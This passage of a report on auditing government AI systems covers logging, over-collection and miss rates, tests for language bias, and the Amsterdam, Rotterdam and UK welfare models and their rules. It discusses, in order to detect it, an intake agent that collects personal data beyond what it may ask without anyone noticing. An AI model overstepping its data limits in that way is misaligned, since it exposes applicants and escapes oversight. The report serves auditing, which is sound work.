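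Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for a surge by finding out which services are most exposed, clarifying which responses are legal and building digital identity checks into the services at greatest risk. With an identity check, an agency can limit how often one person applies, and it can also fill in facts it already holds. But the check can create the friction it was meant to avoid, as fingerprint checks in Jharkhand did for households without a linked Aadhaar number. A benefits office that adopts identity checks should keep another way for people to access its services.

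Asking fewer questions would also help. In 87% of the cases, people had used language models to produce text with little effort, and most of the affected services accepted text, often of any length. Some submissions to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. An intake process that asks for a few specific facts and stops when it has them gives an applicant's agent far less room to send pages of argument.

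## How can such a deployment be audited?

An agent can exceed the limits on what it may ask without anyone noticing, because the agency usually looks only at the finished case. An audit compares what the agent asked and fetched with what the decision required, so it depends on a record of each conversation.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose Maria, the invented bakery worker, appeals because her food aid is lower than she expected. The official who hears the appeal has to retrace how the agent arrived at her income. The log should therefore hold:

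- each question in the agent's own words, the fact behind it and the reason the agent gave for asking
- each record lookup, with the fields the agent requested and the fields the database returned
- each refusal, "I don't know" or silence, with what the agent did next and what happened to the case
- each request for a person, and the time at which a person answered
- the version of the model, its instructions, the list of permitted questions and the eligibility program

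The log needs separate entries for the fields an agent requests and the fields it receives, because a narrow request can still return a whole payroll file. It also needs the model version, because a new model may ask different questions under the same instructions. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the exact release of the Claude model behind the government's question-answering assistant. The service stores questions and answers for 12 months and logs staff access to them. It rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number, but that filter would miss other sensitive details, such as a remark about a violent husband.

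An audit log can become the record that the agent was not supposed to create. A list of applicants who declined to state their immigration status would interest enforcement officers almost as much as the answers. An agency can keep the questions and field names with the case, but count refusals of optional questions without recording who refused.

The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That is too short for benefits cases. Michigan accused people of fraud over claims that were several years old, and a log deleted after six months would have been gone by then. An agency should keep a record of what it asked until it can no longer reopen the case.

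### Scoring one case and a whole service

The table defines four measures and applies them to an invented agency. For one applicant, the minimum data set is six facts. The agent obtained five of them, plus four items it didn't need. In the same month 10,000 people started an application, 1,800 gave up before submitting it, and the agency decided the other 8,200. It approved 5,700 and denied 2,500, including 1,100 procedural denials.

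| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-collection rate | Items outside the minimum data set ÷ all items requested or fetched | 4 ÷ 9 = 44% |
| Miss rate | Necessary items the agent never obtained ÷ items in the minimum data set | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |
| Abandonment rate | Applications started but not submitted ÷ applications started | 1,800 ÷ 10,000 = 18% |
| Procedural denial rate | Procedural denials ÷ applications decided | 1,100 ÷ 8,200 = 13% |

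For each case, an auditor needs both the rate of over-collection and the rate at which the agent fails to ask for information it needs. An agent that asks nothing never over-collects, but an applicant who is never asked about her childcare costs may get too little money.

An audit should also not expect zero over-collection, because an agent has to choose its questions before it knows the answers. For the five applicants to the tax reduction, the better question order took ten questions to collect nine necessary facts, so even a well-designed program has an over-collection rate of 10%. The form that asked everyone every question has a rate of 40%. If an applicant could prove her case with either of two sets of facts, the auditor should compare what the agent collected with the set she chose. The rate also counts a postcode and a psychiatric record as one item each, so an audit should list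 the excess items as well as count them.

Missouri's figure of nearly half was the share of denials that were procedural, which in this example would be 1,100 ÷ 2,500, or 44%. That share falls if the agency turns down more people on the merits, even if just as many lose out over paperwork. The procedural denial rate falls if frustrated people give up before they submit. Counting both procedural denials and people who gave up, as a share of everyone who started, avoids both problems. Here 2,900 of the 10,000 people who started, or 29%, left without anyone deciding whether they qualified.

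No outside standard sets a maximum acceptable figure. Daw and colleagues point out that federal rules require a SNAP interview within 30 days but set no performance standard for how states offer one, and that it is unclear which figures would lead a court to find a violation.

### How many conversations it takes to see a gap

Suppose the agency invents 400 applicants and runs each through the agent twice, once in English and once in Spanish. The agent asks for at least one unnecessary item in 40 of the English conversations (10%) and 52 of the Spanish ones (13%).

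Dividing one rate by the other gives a relative likelihood of 1.3. British government statisticians often use a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as large enough to matter, and 1.3 is outside that range. But chance could also produce it. For two separate groups of *n* conversations with rates *p* and *q*, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately

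(*q* − *p*) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ *n*]

With these numbers, the range runs from 1.4 points in favour of Spanish speakers to 7.4 points against them, so the test can't show whether the agent treats them worse.

That formula ignores that the same applicants took part in both languages. Suppose the agent over-collected in both conversations for 34 applicants, only in Spanish for 18 and only in English for 6. Only the 24 applicants whose results differed provide evidence about the effect of language. The standard error for paired results is √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n*, where *b* is 18 and *c* is 6. The interval then runs from 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, with more over-collection in Spanish throughout. Language models also vary from run to run, so the agency should repeat some English conversations in English to see how often the result changes when the language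 stays the same.

If the agency can't use pairs, for example because it is comparing real applicants, it needs far more conversations. The table assumes a 10% rate in the first group, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

| Rate in the second group | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 200 |
| 15% | About 680 |
| 13% | About 1,770 |
| 11% | About 14,700 |

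An audit that finds no difference in 100 conversations per language rules out very little. Conversely, an auditor who checks ten unrelated traits has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the agent treats everyone alike.

### Invented applicants and paired testers

Invented applicants work well for auditing eligibility decisions because the agency knows the right answer in advance. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the same idea to a model of how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared. Real choices of this kind have no correct answer to check against, so Nowak generated 5.6 million artificial sessions with hidden patterns and tested whether the model recovered them. It passed all sixteen checks. But Nowak had only 46 real sessions, from 12 people, and had trained nothing on real data. The checks therefore show that the method can find patterns its designer planted,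 but they give little evidence about actual people.

The law determines the correct answer in each food aid test case, but someone still has to apply it correctly. In the New York test of benefits agents, one of the researchers got about one in ten cases wrong by hand, so two caseworkers should work out each answer separately. Tests with invented applicants also miss problems that the testers didn't anticipate. Invented applicants don't get frightened or lose their signal in a lift, and one played by a language model may find another language model's questions unusually easy to understand.

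An auditor can use paired testers, two real or invented applicants who match except for one trait, such as an accent, a nationality or a hearing impairment. If the agent asks only one of them for a passport, the trait is the likely reason. This method needs no data about real applicants' ethnicity or health. With a voice agent, though, a recorded accent may not reproduce how a nervous caller behaves, and two human testers always differ in more than one way.

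The US tax authority once used "mystery shoppers" to check its call centres, but Daw and colleagues note the drawback that their queries were artificial. Outsiders can make simple checks without permission. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office rang the Social Security Administration every hour, found waits of 100 minutes and reached a person on only half of the calls. But outsiders can't safely test an application by submitting false facts to a benefits office, because that may be a crime. An agency that wants an independent test therefore has to give the testers a copy of the system or permission to file invented cases.

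### Logs, call-backs and a human comparison

An auditor can rerun the eligibility program on closed cases from the log, removing each fact in turn to see which ones the decision needed. This measures over-collection on real people without contacting them, and real cases include situations that designers forget.

Replaying logged conversations through a new model is less reliable. If the new model asks a different second question, the log has no answer to it, and the auditor has to guess what the applicant would have said from then on. Logs also don't include people who never started, and they don't show who lied or who answered because she thought she had no choice.

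Staff can phone a random sample of applicants, including those who gave up, to find out whether the agent misunderstood them and whether they realised they could skip a question. The federal government already reviews random samples of SNAP case files, but those reviews look for payment errors, as Daw and colleagues note. These calls take staff time and mean more questions for people who have already answered many. The caller should say at the start that the conversation can't affect the applicant's benefit, and the agency has to ensure that this is true.

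Comparing the agent with a human channel shows whether it is better or worse than what people would otherwise get. The comparison is fair only if people are assigned at random, because those who choose to talk to software probably differ from those who phone. A field experiment in Los Angeles, which Daw and colleagues cite, let some SNAP applicants start their interviews on demand and raised approvals by 6%. The same design would work for an agent, as long as anyone assigned to it could still ask for a person. However, doing better than a poor human channel doesn't make an agent good enough, since one could easily have beaten Missouri's call centre and still have turned away thousands of eligible people.

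### Testing for minimisation from outside

An auditor can test whether a system needs a fact without seeing inside it. For a scoring model, the auditor gives every case the same value for one input, such as marital status, and counts how many results change. If none do, the model doesn't need that input. Bashir Rastegarpanah, Krishna Gummadi and Mark Crovella described such a method in 2021, including how to allocate a limited number of test queries. For an agent, the auditor can pose as an invented applicant and decline to answer a different question in each test. If the applicant still gets the correct benefit amount, the agent didn't need that answer.

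Removing one fact at a time to see whether the office needs it can mislead. The woman who earns $8,000 and has two dependants qualifies on either fact alone, so the test would show that the office needs neither, although it needs one of them. An auditor also has to try removing facts in combination. The test also relies on the system's own result being correct. Michigan's fraud software would have passed despite using averaged wages, because removing them would have changed its findings.

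### Amsterdam: a careful audit and a failed pilot

The most thorough published audit of a welfare system concerns Smart Check, a scoring model that Amsterdam trained to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Smart Check was not an AI agent, but its errors led to extra demands for information. Investigators could ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, summon her to a meeting or visit her home.

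Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each application, none of them gender or ethnicity, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The model learned from past investigations, more than half of which were warranted, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of recipients. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants.

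The table compares the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

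Three measures favour Dutch applicants and the last favours non-Dutch ones. This split comes as much from arithmetic as from bad design. Suppose that half the applications in one group and a quarter in a second group contain a mistake, and that in both groups a model catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly flags 20% of correct applications. Out of 100 people in each group, it flags 50 in the first, 10 of them wrongly, and 35 in the second, 15 of them wrongly. A flag is therefore wrong 20% of the time in the first group and 43% of the time in the second, although the model is equally accurate for both.

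Amsterdam chose to equalise the percentage of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave some training cases more weight than others, which removed most of the gap by nationality, but the gap for parents who looked after children full-time grew.

The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Its main effect was to increase the number of investigations, and it was barely more likely than staff had been to find a case that deserved one. Amsterdam shelved it that November. Before the results came in, the city had stated in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost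 all sensitive characteristics. That was true of the earlier test, which shows why a deployer has to keep measuring after launch. During the pilot the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

### Rotterdam: an audit that outsiders had to do

Rotterdam's model scored about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk using 315 inputs, some of which were caseworkers' impressions. Appearing shy to a social worker could count against a person, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

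The city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results, according to WIRED's investigation. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and its training data under freedom of information law, rebuilt the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell called the model essentially "random guessing" (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Some of the people it flagged had to provide documents, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

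### The British fairness analysis

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants wait weeks for a first payment, and the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25. The model, which is still in use, unlike the two Dutch models, refers risky requests to an official, who decides. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports two ratios for each group, one for how likely the model was to refer its members and one for how likely an official was to confirm the suspicion by refusing the payment.

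| Group (compared with) | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that the referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97, no significant difference |
| People who reported an illness (those who did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model sends people aged 55 to 65 for checks nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and it is wrong more often about the older group. The figure of 49 is much weaker evidence because people aged 66 or over made up only 0.1% of the cases.

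DWP considers it a good sign when both ratios move similarly, because this suggests the model refers more people where there is more fraud. The nationality result looks worse on Amsterdam's measure. Officials confirmed referrals of UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Non-UK nationals were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to be honest claimants whom the model wrongly referred.

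Officials don't see the risk score or know that the model sent the case. They also receive randomly chosen low-risk requests, so the department can compare the model with chance. The model found fraudulent requests 2.9 times as well as a random sample. Honest claimants whom it referred typically waited one extra day. But a referral counts as correct if an official refused the payment, so this measure would miss any bias the officials share.

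Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the relevant question, and too few of those referred had answered the others. Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. Asking every claimant about race and religion could make more testing possible, but it would add intrusive questions. For an intake agent, paired testers avoid most of this conflict because their traits are invented.

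### What evaluations of chatbots measure

Evaluations of government chatbots mostly score the answers. The GOV.UK Chat team used one language model to judge whether another's answers were accurate, complete and supported by official guidance. The team also had people check samples and attacked the system to find weaknesses. DSIT's record describes these methods but gives no scores.

Outsiders can find errors in a public chatbot by asking it questions. In March 2024 reporters from The Markup, a news site, tested New York City's chatbot for business owners this way and found that it wrongly said landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and employers could take a share of workers' tips. The city defended the chatbot and kept it online for more than a year.

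Neither evaluation counted unnecessary questions, which was reasonable because neither chatbot took applications. The New York test of ProADA did count questions, but it used simulated households. An agent could match GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy and still ask each applicant ten unnecessary questions. A deployer that moves a chatbot from answering questions to taking applications needs a new evaluation, because the old one tested a different task.

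### Who can demand an audit in the United States

When a state asks to use AI in SNAP that is outside the list of acknowledged systems, the Food and Nutrition Service requires the state to summarize, before launch, how it will audit the technology's individual actions in support of an appeal and how it will monitor accuracy and equity afterwards. An average accuracy figure would not satisfy the appeals requirement, because Maria would need the log of her own conversation at her hearing.

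States only have to notify the service about systems like those on the list, which includes the virtual agents in Georgia and Kentucky. They must then report on the effects, and a notice in January 2026 set out more detailed reporting. According to PRIA's *USDA Refines SNAP Change Reporting for States* (2026), a summary by a policy-tracking service, states would report quarterly from the quarter before a pilot until a year after full introduction, with separate figures for households with an older or disabled member and extra data on automation. Starting before the pilot gives officials a baseline, which Amsterdam lost, but quarterly totals still can't show which question drove people away.

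M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own AI systems. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including on access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum binds the Social Security Administration but not a state welfare office. An agency could also argue that an agent's output is not a principal basis for a decision if the agent only gathers answers, but that argument would be weak if an unfinished conversation leads to a denial.

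Applicants can go to court, as they did in Missouri, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and plaintiffs have to obtain the records first.

### Europe's postponed duties

The *EU AI Act* classifies as high-risk any system that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. Deployers of such a system must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, register it in an EU database and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights demand the system's documentation.

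Public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which can order a system's withdrawal. An intake agent's assessment would be a good place to list each question the agent asks and the reason for it.

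None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems. The official reason is that technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published one standard for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Campaigners had opposed any delay. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the change a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply".

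An intake agent may also fall outside the high-risk rules. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment, and a deployer could argue that collecting answers is only preparation. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. An agent that decides which follow-up questions a poor household must answer is arguably profiling, but courts have not yet decided this. Data protection law already lets a European applicant challenge an unnecessary question.

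### Trade secrets and other reasons for secrecy

Suppliers and agencies often refuse to open their systems to inspection. When Idaho cut the care budgets of disabled adults on Medicaid, it called the formula a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose it, and in 2016 the court held that Idaho's method of setting the budgets violated due process.

The British government argues that disclosure would show fraudsters how to avoid detection. The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) public transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the model's name and version. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group, reports in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

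Some secrecy about fraud checks is reasonable, but it can't justify hiding an intake agent's questions, which any applicant hears, or the eligibility rules, which are public. An outside auditor can test the agent's behaviour without reading the supplier's code, as long as the contract allows it and gives the agency the full logs. Personal data is a better reason for caution. Amsterdam protected it by running tests from journalists at Lighthouse Reports on the city's own computers and returning only totals for each group. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

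Applicants want to know more than most agencies publish. The American Public Human Services Association's *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* reports focus groups with 13 current or recent SNAP recipients, who wanted to know how and why agencies used AI, what happened to their data and how to give feedback. All of them wanted an alternative to AI. Thirteen people can't represent the 42 million in the programme, but their requests are easy to meet. A short format probably helps. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, and those who read a short card worked faster and wrote better emails than those who read the full report.

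### Audits that change nothing

Amsterdam ended its project because of its own measurements, but Britain carried on despite comparable warnings. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions had already found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, which the department said raised "no immediate concerns". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The charity's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* explains that a parliamentary committee's criticism then led the department to promise to publish such analyses regularly. When the 2025 assessment found more gaps, the department promised to retrain the model and kept it running in the meantime.

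The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026 without action. It concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) relies partly on classified information that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". But a model can treat nationalities differently without that input, as Amsterdam's did. The published figures don't separate EU citizens from other non-UK nationals, so outsiders can't check the IMA's conclusion.

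DWP had reasons to continue, since the model saves money and the typical delay for honest claimants is a day. But its assessment set no figure at which it would have stopped. An agency should choose that figure before launch, before it knows the result. It could decide, for example, to suspend the agent if paired tests show a gap between languages that chance can't explain, or if more than one applicant in five leaves without a decision. The agency also has to keep enough trained staff to take the cases back, because if it has replaced its interviewers everywhere, it can't switch off a faulty agent without closing the service. Indiana could halt its new system partly because 33 counties had never left the old one.
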